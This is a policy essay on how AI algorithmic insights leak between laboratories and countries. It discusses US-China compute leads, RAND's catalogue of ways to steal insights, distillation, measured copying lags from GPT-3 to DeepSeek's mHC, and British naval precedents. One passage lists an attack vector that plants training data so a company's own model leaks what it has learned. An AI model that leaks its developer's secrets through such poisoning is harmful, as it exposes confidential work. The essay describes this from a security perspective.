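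Rhodium Group thinks an inconsistent mix of the two policies is most likely, partly because people disagree about whether tight controls help. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, has argued that they push China toward self-sufficiency and that it is better to keep Chinese companies dependent on American chips. Controls have probably encouraged Chinese chipmaking, but the projections suggest that loosening them would shrink the lead more reliably than keeping them. Even under optimistic assumptions about Chinese factories, the projected lead in 2030 is larger with strict controls than with loose ones.

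If American compute were split equally among five firms, a national lead of 17 to 1 would give each firm 3.4 times the compute of a fully pooled Chinese program. A lead of 5 to 1 would give each firm the same amount, and a lead of 3 to 1 would give each only 60 percent as much. In that last case, a Chinese program could lead at the frontier without any breakthrough.

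## How algorithmic knowledge leaves the laboratory that found it

A compute lead helps a state recover from a rival's breakthrough only once the state has learned about the method. It could learn that a new method exists, for instance because a Chinese laboratory suddenly trains good models on far fewer chips. It could learn roughly what the method is, such as a different way for a model to store what it has read. It could learn the recipe, meaning the code, settings, data and order of steps that make the method work. Or it could obtain the finished model without knowing how the rival trained it.

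Once a state's laboratories know that a breakthrough exists, they know that a search for it will succeed, and a rough idea of how it works narrows the search to a few experiments. If the state gets the training recipe, it can train its own, larger model. If it gets only the finished model and has ten times its rival's chips, it can run ten times as many copies, but it falls behind again when the rival trains the next model.

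| Route | That it exists | Roughly what it is | The recipe | The finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | Yes | Yes | Much of it | No |
| Open-weight releases | Yes | Yes, for the model's design | Little about training | Yes |
| Staff who change employers | Yes | Yes | The parts they worked on | No |
| Talk among researchers | Yes | Often | Only if it is short | No |
| Study of a released product | Yes | Sometimes | Rarely | No |
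| Distillation | Yes | Sometimes | No | An imitation |
| Espionage | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if spies copy the weights |
| Independent rediscovery | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Open-weight releases reveal less about how a model was trained than the word "open" suggests. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* notes that developers who publish a model's parameters seldom publish the training data or code. DeepSeek's technical report on V3 supplied much of the information missing from the weights.

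A laboratory that rediscovers a method does not learn who else has it. American companies could therefore catch up with China without anyone in Washington knowing they had been behind.

### What makes a method hard to keep secret

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest study of how methods leave a laboratory, and it sets out what an AI developer would have to do to protect them. It defines an algorithmic insight as any new technique, method or piece of design know-how that makes AI systems materially better, for example more efficient or easier to deploy. The definition covers the main training run, later training and the running of finished models, but excludes weights, raw data and anything already public.

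Four properties affect how easily an insight escapes:

- **Size.** One person can memorize a trick that takes three sentences to explain, but not a training system with tens of thousands of lines of code.
- **Access.** The more engineers need an insight for their work, the more people can leak it.
- **Medium.** An insight may exist in code, in documents, in slides for managers or only in someone's head, and a spy needs a different approach for each.
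- **Observability.** Outsiders can detect some insights from the way a product behaves.

An insight's value to whoever gets it also depends on its transferability and shelf life. Transferability is how well it works on other models and hardware, and shelf life is how long it stays valuable before better methods replace it or other people find it.

Some of the most valuable insights are among the easiest to leak. Participants in the RAND study said that the attention mechanism behind the Transformer could have escaped through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. This strengthens the case for the hedge, because the discoveries a state would most want to copy are not necessarily the best protected.

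The more people know a method, the more likely it is to leak. If each person who knows it has a one-in-a-thousand chance each month of passing it, knowingly or not, to someone working for another state, the chance that it escapes within a year is 30 percent when 30 people know it and 97 percent when 300 do. Nobody has measured the monthly rate, but the comparison shows why Aschenbrenner's hope of protecting American secrets depends on letting only a few dozen people know each one.

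### Forty-four ways to steal an insight

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 attack vectors, or ways to obtain an insight without authorization, ranging from stolen passwords to a military takeover of the building. Most come from RAND's earlier work on protecting model weights. The six new ones exist mainly because people can pass on an idea without copying a file. In these, an attacker draws an idea out of someone in conversation, exploits former employees, reads a screen over someone's shoulder, watches from outside the building, watches from inside it, or plants training data that makes a company's own model leak what it has learned.

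The team consulted 20 experts in security and AI research, ten of them in person at a San Francisco workshop in May 2025. The experts judged which attack vectors were feasible for five classes of attacker, ranging from an amateur with a few days and $1,000 to a state agency with 1,000 specialists, several years and up to $1 billion. They thought even the amateur could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees. They worried most about human intelligence, which includes bribery, seduction, planted job applicants and employees who say too much at conferences. These ratings are opinions about what attackers could do, and the study does not estimate how often attacks succeed.

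The central protection in RAND's five-level security framework is compartmentalization, which means dividing people, documents and computers so that few employees know a complete method. At the second level, teams share sensitive work only with colleagues who need it. At the third, the company keeps formal lists of who may know what and monitors staff for signs of theft. At the fourth, encryption separates the compartments, so a planted employee would see only one area of research, and staff accept limits on travel, remote work and social media. At the fifth, researchers handle the most sensitive insights only in isolated facilities, may live on site, and never belong to more than one of the top compartments.

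These measures hinder research because AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. The experts largely agreed that strong protection against capable states was necessary and would be expensive, but disagreed about whether it was worth it. Even for the fifth level, RAND says only that one could plausibly claim it would stop *most* top-priority operations by the most capable states. A rival that protected its breakthrough this well would face the same drawbacks.

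RAND adds that a stolen recipe is valuable only to someone with enough compute, data and engineering talent to use it. The United States has all three, so it would gain more from stealing a Chinese recipe than most others would.

### Why reasoning models were easy to notice

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues contrast insights that outsiders readily notice and reverse-engineer, such as the concept of a reasoning model, with subtle training tricks that have no obvious signature.

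A reasoning model writes out a long series of intermediate steps each time someone asks it a question, so its users can observe some of the method's effects. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, customers could see that it took longer over hard problems, that they were paying for the extra text and that the answers were better. OpenAI also said that it had used reinforcement learning, so competitors knew what to try even though they did not know the training procedure.

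Developers filter training data before they release a model, so a better filter leaves no trace except better parameters. A competitor who notices the improvement cannot tell whether it came from the filter, a larger training run or a new design, even if the developer publishes the weights. A trick that makes a model cheaper to run is even easier to hide, because the company can keep charging the old price.

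Even a method that outsiders could observe in a product stays hidden until someone releases one that uses it. According to Buck's post for the AI safety group Redwood Research, *How useful is the information you get*, OpenAI kept o1 secret for ten months. The press had reported the project's name, Q*, by November 2023, so outsiders knew that something existed but had little idea how it worked. Buck has also heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed its competitors already knew the method. If this account is right, a discovery valuable to every leading laboratory stayed inside one company for most of a year, despite the industry's reputation for leaks.

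### Distillation

Distillation lets a competitor copy much of what a model can do without learning the method behind it. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy essay, accuses Chinese laboratories of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models and train their own models on those outputs. It cites an article in a Chinese state-owned outlet that called distillation a "back door" that the country's laboratories depend on, and a former ByteDance researcher who called it a shortcut that lets them avoid building their own data pipelines.

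OpenAI and Google have condemned the practice too. The White House science office has published a memo on it, and a House committee unanimously approved a bill against it. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. It wants Congress to make clear that such distillation is illegal, which suggests that current law leaves some doubt. It also blames distillation, together with smuggled and rented chips, for how closely Chinese models follow American ones. The two quoted admissions support the claim that distillation is common, but they don't show how much it helps Chinese models keep up.

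Distillation would have to run the other way to help the hedge. If a Chinese company made a breakthrough and sold access to the resulting model, American firms could query it and train on the answers, but that would help them less than copying the method. In the earlier case, a state has ten units of compute, its rival has one, and the rival's secret method gives a thirtyfold gain in training. By distilling the rival's model, the state gets something close to it and can run about ten times as many copies. But in training the next model, the state still has ten effective units against the rival's 30. If the rival's secret is a way to *run* models with less compute, distillation gives the state nothing, because the answers are the same however much compute produced them.

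### How much insiders know

In his post, Buck estimates how much an employee of a leading AI company knows that a well-informed outsider does not. He imagines a crystal ball that shows him everything he would otherwise learn n months from now, and asks how large n must be for it to be as useful as a job at such a company. His median guess is 2.5 months, and the company staff he asked had a similar median.

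Buck says he is unsure of the estimate and would like to see a proper survey. It also measures something different from what matters for the hedge, because he counts only information that helps make AI safe and considers algorithmic advances the least important kind for that purpose. The outsider in his estimate is himself, a researcher with many friends at these companies. Some of them occasionally tell him things that sound like important trade secrets, and he hears good gossip about one company from friends at another. An American official trying to follow a laboratory in Hangzhou probably has far fewer such contacts.

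Even if the figure did apply to algorithms, the longer delays would matter more than the average. At the two rates of progress used earlier, threefold and tenfold a year, 2.5 months of ordinary progress is worth only about 1.3 to 1.6 times the compute, but ten months is worth 2.5 to 6.8 times. By Buck's account, OpenAI finished the main training run for GPT-4 about seven months before releasing the model, and held o1 for ten months before releasing it. At the higher rate, ten months of progress is enough to overcome the 3.5-fold compute lead that Parrack estimates one American laboratory has over a Chinese one.

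Buck thinks the insiders' advantage will shrink in the short term, because competition pushes companies to release models soon after training them. He expects it to grow if one company pulls far ahead, perhaps because its AI systems are speeding up its research. That company would face less pressure to release models, and the gossip might stop. A secret breakthrough that gave a Chinese laboratory a comfortable lead could have the same effect.

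### What American laboratories withhold

Outsiders know little about how American companies train their best reasoning models, or how they shape a model's character and combine that with reinforcement learning. But Buck doubts that the companies have many large algorithmic secrets, since open-weight models are not far behind despite being trained with less compute and worse data. He concedes that distillation makes this comparison misleading, because a model trained on a stronger model's outputs can perform well even if its developer's own methods are poor.

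He also mentions that OpenAI and Anthropic had both worked out the better balance between model size and training data before Google's DeepMind published it in 2022. Their secrecy stopped mattering once DeepMind published, because a method that several laboratories know stays secret only until one of them chooses to disclose it.

### Whether Chinese laboratories are still publishing

Chinese companies are currently the most likely to play that role. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that observers have predicted a clampdown since DeepSeek released R1, yet open releases have continued. In October 2026, the weights of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 were available to download (EconoTimes, *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public*, 2026). Anthropic argued in May that Chinese laboratories seemed to be moving away from open source and keeping their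 best models proprietary. Both can be true, since a company can publish one model while selling access to a better one. In that case, the newest methods might stay private.

Beijing is considering tighter controls on AI technology leaving China. In July it discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai whether to restrict foreign access to China's most advanced models. The meetings also covered tougher penalties for stealing AI technology, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). On October 16 the commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The proposal exempts anything already public through papers or open-source releases, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). It also exempts foreign customers who use Chinese models through websites,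 apps or programming interfaces, so knowledge could still leave through queries to those products.

New open releases would need a license, which the commerce ministry says it would grant automatically, "basically as soon as it is declared", according to TrustList's *China drafts export limits on 23 AI technologies, models included*. The controls would reportedly apply to any model that took 10^26 operations to train, has two trillion parameters or ranks among the world's top ten. The rules are still in draft, but exporters must already register transfers of the listed technologies. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that, within a week, an account linked to state television said DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered for open releases.

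Little has changed so far for ordinary commercial research. Public comment on the rules closed on November 15, and they still appear to be a draft. But a company that once decided alone whether to publish may have to tell the government first, and officials who learn of an important method that way could ask the company to keep it secret.

The draft is much stricter about government work. It would ban the export of core technology from models trained on sensitive national data and from AI agents that serve national defense or core government functions, according to the state newspaper Global Times (*China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls*, 2026).

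Chinese opinion on openness is unsettled. Webster points out that when Xi Jinping called for open source in July, he also called for security and control, and concludes that the government has not yet decided how to balance them. At the Shanghai conference where Xi spoke, laboratory leaders reported no official pressure to close their models, although Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) suspects the consensus is less durable than they believe.

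### A program that publishes nothing and sells nothing

If Beijing moved a breakthrough into a secret state program, outsiders would have no papers, open weights or product to study or distill. The United States could then learn the method only through people, espionage or its own research.

Even after a state took over the discovery, people would still know about it. A company or university may well have made it, leaving behind colleagues, drafts and old code. If researchers stopped publishing and attending conferences, outsiders would also have a hint that something existed, though not what it was. But a state can isolate its staff more thoroughly than a company can. RAND expects that a company aiming for the highest security levels might need government help with vetting employees and years to build the facilities, while a state may already have the vetting system and the facilities. Beijing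 also reportedly requires some private-sector AI researchers to get approval for foreign travel. AI Tool Briefing's *China Locks Down AI Talent* gives the most detailed account, but it is a blog post that relies on other outlets. If it is correct, the state chooses these researchers by the strategic importance of their work, regardless of rank.

Espionage could obtain the whole breakthrough, including the recipe and the weights. American intelligence agencies belong to RAND's strongest class of attacker, but that class can mount only a handful of top-priority operations, and an agency has no reason to aim one at a breakthrough it hasn't detected. Learning that the breakthrough exists may therefore be the most valuable step, because the agency could then direct its best resources at the right laboratory. The rival might reveal the breakthrough by using its new ability, for example in cyberattacks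 of unexpected quality.

Stolen documents can also be false. RAND's fourth security level includes misinformation that a company plants to trace leaks. A Chinese program could do the same, and American laboratories would then use compute testing a recipe that doesn't work. A large compute lead helps here too, because a state with plenty of chips can test more recipes.

Rediscovery is the one route that secrecy cannot close, and the United States would have an advantage because its laboratories can test more ideas. How much time the rival's secrecy buys depends on how soon they would find the method anyway. Suppose that would take a months on average and that spies or talk would deliver the method in b months on average. If each has a constant chance of happening in any month, independently of the other, the average wait for whichever comes first is

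1 / (1/a + 1/b)

With a = 12 and b = 24, the wait is 8 months. If tighter secrecy doubles b to 48, the wait rises only to 9.6 months. If American laboratories would need 60 months to find the method (a = 60), doubling b raises the wait from 17 months to 27.

Laboratories that read the same papers, use similar chips and work on the same problems are likely to make the same discoveries, as three of them did with the balance between model size and data. A Chinese program that built on unpublished work, or on a kind of AI that no American laboratory was pursuing, would have much longer before anyone else found its method. If laboratories in both countries publish less, they will have less in common and will probably take longer to rediscover each other's methods.

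## How long copying has taken in AI

After hearing about a rival's method, a state still has to do more work to copy it. The copying lag is the time from the rival's first use of the method to the state's use of it at scale, and the work has five stages.

| Stage | What it takes | What ten times the compute does |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | A release, a leak or a rumor, and someone who sees why it matters | Nothing |
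| Working out the method | Papers, insiders, or trial and error | Helps only where the laboratory has to search by experiment |
| Testing | Many small training runs, some of them failures | Shortens it, though less than tenfold |
| Training at scale | Thousands of chips for weeks or months | Shortens it, or gives a bigger model in the same time |
| Putting to use | Safety tests, products, and chips to serve customers | Serves more users sooner, but leaves the tests as long as before |

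In an invented example, a state with no more compute than its rival needs four months to notice a new method, two to work it out, three to test it, two to train a large model and one to put it to use, or twelve months in all. Ten times the compute would cut testing to just under a month, if research speeds up a little over threefold as Parrack's estimate implies, and could at best cut training to a week. The lag would fall to about eight months. If the rival hid its method and noticing it took sixteen months, the same compute lead would cut the lag from 24 months to about 20. Extra compute generally does little to reduce the delay that secrecy adds to the early stages, because it mostly shortens the later ones.

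The state might also train for the full two months and finish with a model that had ten times the training compute.

### Two years to replicate GPT-3

OpenAI published GPT-3, the language model ChatGPT descends from, in May 2020. It sold access to the model but did not release its parameters. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a Rethink Priorities report by Ben Cottier, traces how GPT-3 and eight similar models were developed. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months after GPT-3 was published. Meta was the first company to deliberately replicate GPT-3, with OPT-175B, after 23 months.

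For most groups trying to copy GPT-3, the main obstacle was compute, followed by engineering experience. Cottier estimates that GPT-3's final training run cost $12 million in compute and that the whole project, including experiments and failures, cost $49 million. The research collective EleutherAI tried to replicate GPT-3 but had not succeeded when he wrote. By 2022, Meta's final training run cost about $1.7 million, largely because newer chips did more computation per dollar.

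Google and DeepMind already had the chips, data and engineers, but according to Cottier they lacked the insight that a model like GPT-3 would be so useful and that making language models bigger improved them so predictably. DeepMind had been paying closer attention to scale, while Google's other researchers took an estimated 18 months to surpass GPT-3. Google probably had more compute than OpenAI at the time, so this is one of the few cases where the copier had the compute advantage that the hedge requires. Its delay came mostly from being slow to notice the advance, even though OpenAI had published its results.

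Meta's case is similar. Cottier estimates that the OPT project itself took about 78 days, roughly a ninth of the 23 months. More chips would have shortened only those 78 days, unless the expense had kept Meta from starting sooner.

Cottier also guesses that if OpenAI had published nothing, another laboratory would have built a model with GPT-3's abilities or discovered the scaling laws behind it within six months, with a 90 percent interval of 1 to 18 months. The central guess supports the hedge, at least where several well-funded laboratories are working on the same thing. At the upper end, a rival would have sole use of its discovery for 18 months.

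### From o1 to R1

Reasoning models spread faster. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 a little over four months later, on January 20, 2025. DeepSeek had no paper to follow, so it devised its own training procedure. Its shortage of chips made little difference, probably because every developer was still spending little on reinforcement learning.

Four months is the lag between the two releases, and it understates how long OpenAI had the method to itself. If Buck is right that the company kept o1 secret for ten months, the lag from first use was up to fourteen months. In general,

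lag in use = lag between releases + leader's delay before release − follower's delay before release

DeepSeek must have had a working R1 for some time before it released the model, so the true figure is somewhat below fourteen.

Correcting for publication delays can also shorten the estimated lag. DeepMind trained Gopher in December 2020 but published it a year later, 19 months after GPT-3. Cottier estimates that OpenAI could have published GPT-3 four months earlier than it did. The lag in use was therefore about 11 months (19 + 4 − 12).

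### What others rebuilt from R1

R1 is the best-documented case of Americans copying a Chinese method. DeepSeek published the method, so nobody had to detect it. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company released the parameters of R1, R1-Zero (a version trained by reinforcement learning alone) and six smaller models, along with the code for running them.

*100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the replications, notes that DeepSeek did not release its training data or the settings for the supervised stages, in which the model learns from worked examples. DeepSeek did name its reinforcement learning algorithm and said that it rewarded answers according to fixed rules, but the best design for the algorithm and the rewards was still an open question.

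American groups began copying R1 almost at once. Before the end of January, researchers at Berkeley had built TinyZero, a cheap, small-scale imitation of R1-Zero, and Hugging Face had begun Open-R1, an attempt to reproduce the whole pipeline in public. Another project, DeepScaleR, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 40,000 math problems, according to *How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities* (2025).

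The groups in the survey took two approaches. Many used distillation, in which they had R1 write out solutions and trained a smaller model on the results. Hugging Face collected 220,000 math problems this way, with two to four R1 solutions for each. Two copies with 32 billion parameters, one of them by the Chinese security company Qihoo 360, scored about 73 percent on the 2024 AIME, a hard American high-school mathematics contest. DeepSeek's own model of that size, trained the same way, scored 72.6 percent. But distillation requires a released model, so it could not be used to copy a breakthrough that a rival kept secret.

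The other approach was to repeat the reinforcement learning itself, which is closer to what a state would have to do with a method it had only heard described. Zhang and colleagues report a 32-billion-parameter copy that scored 48.1 percent on the same contest, compared with 47.0 for DeepSeek's own experiment at that size. The full R1, with about 20 times as many parameters, scored 79.8. Within about a hundred days, outsiders had reproduced the method at a modest scale but had not yet reached the stage that needs the most compute.

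American companies could also have rebuilt R1's published method, but they hardly needed to. OpenAI had announced o3, its successor to o1, a month before R1 came out, and Anthropic released a reasoning model five weeks after R1, too soon to have started from it. R1 therefore shows how quickly academics can rebuild a published method, but it is much weaker evidence of how quickly an American company would catch up on a method it did not already have.

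### Copying in 2026

A change to how the Transformer's layers are connected provides a better test of the later stages. Each layer of a language model adds its output to a running total that passes through the whole network, which is called a residual connection. Earlier researchers had tried splitting the total into several parallel streams and letting the model learn how to mix them, but the mixing can amplify signals until training becomes unstable. SiliconANGLE's *DeepSeek develops mHC AI architecture to boost model performance* (2026) reports that DeepSeek published a fix on December 31, 2025, called manifold-constrained hyper-connections, or mHC. It forces the numbers in each row and column of the mixing table to be non-negative and add up to one, so mixing averages the streams and cannot amplify them.

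By March 2026, *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) had rebuilt mHC in a small model with 781 million parameters to study it. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes DeepSeek's use of mHC in its own V4 model, which was out by April. In August, about eight months after the mHC paper appeared, a Korean laboratory adopted the method for a large model, Motif 3.

The Korean engineers could not use the recipe as published. *Motif 3* (2026) explains that mHC also multiplies each layer's output by a factor that can rise to two. In a model as large and deep as theirs, this produced a growing number of extreme values. The engineers kept the original factor at the start of training, then gradually lowered its ceiling from two to one. This is a typical fourth-stage problem, since it came from the model's size and depth. A laboratory with more chips can do more large trial runs and will run into such faults sooner, but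 it still has to identify them and devise a fix.

American examples are harder to document, because the leading American companies rarely say whose ideas they use. A smaller company, Writer, did so in its *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (August 2026), which describes a model it refined with anchored supervised fine-tuning. He Zhu and six colleagues had posted that technique in September 2025, eleven months earlier. It comes after the main training run, so trying it takes fairly little compute. Writer may have taken an interest in it only after most of the eleven months had passed.

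On November 23, 2026, Z.ai released GLM-5.4 and said that a new design lets its 750 billion parameters match models with two to three trillion, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If that is true and no American laboratory already has an equivalent, the time until one does will be another useful measurement of how long copying takes.

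### Gaps between whole models

Because there are few case histories, people often look more broadly at how many months one country's best models trail the other's. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, based on an index that combines many test scores. It also finds that from January to May 2026, the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, trailed the best closed models by an average of four months. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 reached a score in April that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier.

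The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, arrived at a longer lag. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the American frontier. It used a method from educational testing, which treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model i has a single ability, θ, and each task j a single difficulty, δ, and the chance of success depends only on the difference between them:

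p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. On CAISI's scale, every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 12 times DeepSeek V4's.

A single ability number does not fit V4 well. V4 tied GPT-5.5 at 96 percent on one set of contest math problems, but it solved only 46 percent of a set of abstract puzzles, compared with 79 percent for GPT-5.5. CAISI weighted five fields equally, and only one of the nine tests it reported for V4 covers abstract reasoning, so that test probably counts for a fifth of the result. A different weighting would give a different number of months. Two of the tests are private, which keeps developers from training on them but also prevents outsiders from checking the result, and CAISI is part of one of the two governments in the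 race.

CAISI's estimate that V4 was eight months behind deserves more trust than DeepSeek's estimate of two months, because CAISI committed to its tests in advance, whereas DeepSeek chose tests on which V4 appeared to be closer.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, raises the same difficulty. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) compares it with American models on two indexes. The index from the company Artificial Analysis leans heavily toward short coding and agent tasks, while Epoch AI's accounts for how hard each test is.

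| Model | Basis of comparison | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Tests chosen by DeepSeek | About 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Tests chosen by the US government | About 8 |
| Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Kimi K3 | Epoch AI's index, preliminary score | 4.4 to 5.3 |

All these lags measure the time since American models had the ability the Chinese model has now. scaling01 also estimates the forward lag, which is how long Chinese laboratories will need to match what American ones have already built. For Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, the central estimates run from about 8.6 to 11 months, roughly twice the backward lag. The forward lag is more relevant to the hedge, because a state that discovers it is behind wants to know how long catching up will take. But it is a forecast that depends on trends that may not last.

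Stanford's AI Index for 2026 puts the best American model 2.7 percent ahead of the best Chinese one on a leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes. Such ratings have no natural zero, so adding 1,000 points to every rating would shrink the percentage without changing how the models compare. If the top rating is about 1,500, a 2.7 percent gap is 40 points, and by the usual formula users would prefer the American model only about 56 percent of the time. This small preference doesn't show how many months separate the two models.

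### Signs that the gap may widen

Reports in November 2026 suggested that Chinese laboratories were about to slow down. People familiar with the matter told The Business Times that Z.ai had missed its November target for releasing GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion parameters. One of them blamed the delay partly on American companies' defenses against distillation, and expected new limits on renting chips abroad to push the release into 2027. Moonshot, which normally releases a major model every six months, expected to need a year or more if it lost its overseas compute entirely.

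DeepSeek's researchers estimated in October that they were three to six months behind the American leaders, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). They thought the lag could grow to nine months if they lost all access to distillation.

Both companies could gain from exaggerating or downplaying the effect of American restrictions, and the figures are secondhand. Still, they are consistent with the division into stages. Moonshot's forecast is about testing and training, which take longer with fewer chips. DeepSeek's forecast implies that distillation has been saving it three to six months. A state trying to copy a method its rival never released could not use distillation, so nine months is probably a better starting estimate for it than the shorter lags in the table.

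### Why the measured lags may not apply

Most of these numbers come from cases where a side with less compute caught up with a side that had more, but the hedge depends on the reverse. A copier with more compute should be able to test and train faster. But Chinese laboratories have known for years where to look, because the leaders sell their models to the public and everyone expects the next advance to come from them. American laboratories have had less practice at watching for new methods from laboratories that are behind them. Google's slow response to GPT-3 suggests that this inexperience can cause a delay longer than the time extra chips save.

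Release dates are also a poor guide to when a laboratory first had an ability. Anthropic's staff were using a version of Mythos Preview by February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. The error cancels out if both sides hold their models back for about the same time, but not if one of them stops releasing its best models.

A gap in scores also doesn't show how much of the gap comes from methods. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, a seven-month lag means the American leader has about 4.3 times the effective compute of its Chinese counterpart. Using Parrack's figure of a 3.5-fold American lead in chips, American methods would be about 1.2 times as efficient as Chinese ones. Using Pilz and Khan's figure of a tenfold lead, the Chinese laboratories would be getting more than twice as much out of each chip.

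Better methods could explain that, but so could help from American technology. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) separates what China builds with its own compute, talent and data from what it derives from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and other channels. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, published in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), found increasingly sophisticated ways of training on American models' output. An official who saw the gap shrink by two months could not tell from the scores whether a Chinese laboratory had improved its methods or had become better at evading an American company's defenses. If the laboratory kept its best method out of its public models, that method would not change the measured gap.

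The most serious problem is that the record leaves out methods that have not yet spread, because nobody can measure their copying lag. Even o1 is in the record only because OpenAI decided to sell it. Suppose half of all breakthroughs are leaky and reach other laboratories after six months on average, while the other half are well kept and take 60 months on average, each with a constant chance of spreading in any month. Two years after the discoveries, 98 percent of the leaky methods would have spread, but only 33 percent of the well-kept ones. Averaging the lags of the methods that had spread would give seven months, although the true average is 33. One would therefore expect to observe lags of four to eight months whether or not some laboratories can keep a secret for years.

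## Secret discoveries and fast imitation before modern AI

Modern AI is too young to show how long anyone can keep a major method secret. Older cases cover decades, and governments have since disclosed some discoveries they once hid. The closest historical match for the hedge is nineteenth-century British naval policy, when Britain relied on its shipyards much as a state with a compute lead would rely on its chips.

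### Gloire and Warrior

From 1817 Britain tried to keep a fleet as strong as the next two navies combined. A new type of warship could threaten that lead by making existing ships obsolete. Lambert argues in *Politics, Technology and Policy-Making, 1859-1865* that Britain "deliberately allowed the French to make the running" with armored ships, because its larger maritime industry could outbuild France if necessary. By March 1858 the British had a design for an armored frigate, but they did not want to start an arms race.

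France ordered its first three seagoing ironclads that month. The lead ship, Gloire, had a steam engine and a wooden hull under more than four inches of iron. Its designer, Dupuy de Lôme, promised that one such ship among wooden ones would be like a lion in a flock of sheep. According to *The Great Race* (Breemer, 2011), the British found out through one of their officers, Lieutenant Colonel Claremont, who visited the yard in Toulon, saw the ship under construction and asked about its guns and engine. He also watched French tests in which solid shot broke against iron plates at twenty meters.

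Sir Baldwin Walker, who was responsible for British warship design, at first played down the French "experiment". He then changed his mind and wrote that it was not in the interest of a country with so large a navy to introduce costly new types of ship until foreign powers forced it to, and that France had now done so. The Admiralty ordered Warrior in May 1859, fourteen months after France ordered Gloire. Warrior had an iron hull and was nearly twice the size of Gloire. It entered service in the summer of 1861, about a year after Gloire's sea trials.

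France planned ten more ironclads in 1860 and hoped to finish them within 18 months, but it did not complete them until 1865 to 1867. Lambert dates the effective end of the race to December 1861, when Napoleon III gave up the power to raise extra money without consulting the legislature. Britain made more than four times as much iron as France, and in this case that lead in capacity was enough for Britain to recover.

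However, conditions were unusually favorable for imitation. Both navies had built armored floating batteries during the Crimean War, so Britain already understood the principle. Warships also take many months to build in yards full of workers, and a foreign officer was able to see this one. The case supports the premises about replication and usable capacity, but it is weak evidence that knowledge of a *hidden* method will spread.

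### Was it really a policy?

Breemer's account gives reasons to doubt that the British were following a plan. Sir John Pakington, the minister in charge of the navy, was "mortified and vexed" at the ground Britain had lost, which would be odd if Britain had waited on purpose. The navy had no department to study strategy or foreign fleets, and for the next two decades it built a jumble of one-off "reply ships" as each foreign novelty appeared. But Walker said he had often stated his principle before, so he probably did not invent it to excuse the delay. McTavish's *Building a Warrior* treats Warrior as part of the navy's own move from wooden to iron hulls, which began in 1845, and so as only partly a reply to France.

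Fuller's *Seagoing purposes indispensable to the defence of this country* criticizes Britain's reply. The royal dockyards were already full of unarmored steamships, and private builders were late with the ironclads. In early 1861, naval members of the Admiralty's board feared that France might command the Channel by the spring of 1862. Warrior's designers had left its ends unarmored so that it could sail anywhere in the world, although the immediate threat was across the Channel. Lord Palmerston, the prime minister, called it "a fine yacht, but not an efficient Ship of War". American compute raises a similar difficulty, since companies have already committed most of it to other work.

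Britain was much slower to copy other French advances. In 1872 France began the first armored warship to make extensive use of steel. British yards took seven years to follow with ships built partly of steel, and another ten to complete the change to steel armor. Britain produced about four times as much steel as France, but this did not help much while most of it came from the Bessemer process, which gave metal of uneven quality that tended to break. The French used a more expensive process that gave a purer steel. In 1874 the British navy's chief designer visited the French works at Le Creusot to learn how they did it, and then ordered French steel for two small ships.

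Some French officers had looked for an innovation that would still favor France after Britain copied it. In 1822 the artillery officer Henri-Joseph Paixhans proposed small steamships that fired explosive shells. He accepted that the British would adopt them too, but expected France to benefit anyway, because the new ships would need few experienced sailors and Britain's main advantage was its large supply of them. He was wrong about the sailors, but he reasoned correctly that a state's lead survives copying only if the new method still needs the resource the state has most of.

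### HMS Dreadnought

In 1906 Britain introduced HMS Dreadnought, which combined steam turbines with a main battery of heavy guns of a single size and made every other battleship obsolete, including Britain's own. Ross's *HMS Dreadnought (1906)* summarizes the historian John Brooks's argument that this was a mistake. According to Brooks, the Admiralty had long declined to promote radical changes and had relied on British shipbuilding to answer foreign ones. He argues that Admiral Sir John Fisher, by abandoning that policy, provoked the rivalry with Germany that he wanted to avoid.

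Ross disagrees with Brooks's starting point, arguing that Fisher cared more about a fast new type of cruiser and that Dreadnought was a logical step toward it. An Italian designer and an American officer had also published articles on the idea of a single-caliber battleship by 1903. Waiting is less attractive when a rival may be about to move, and historians still disagree about how much that influenced Fisher.

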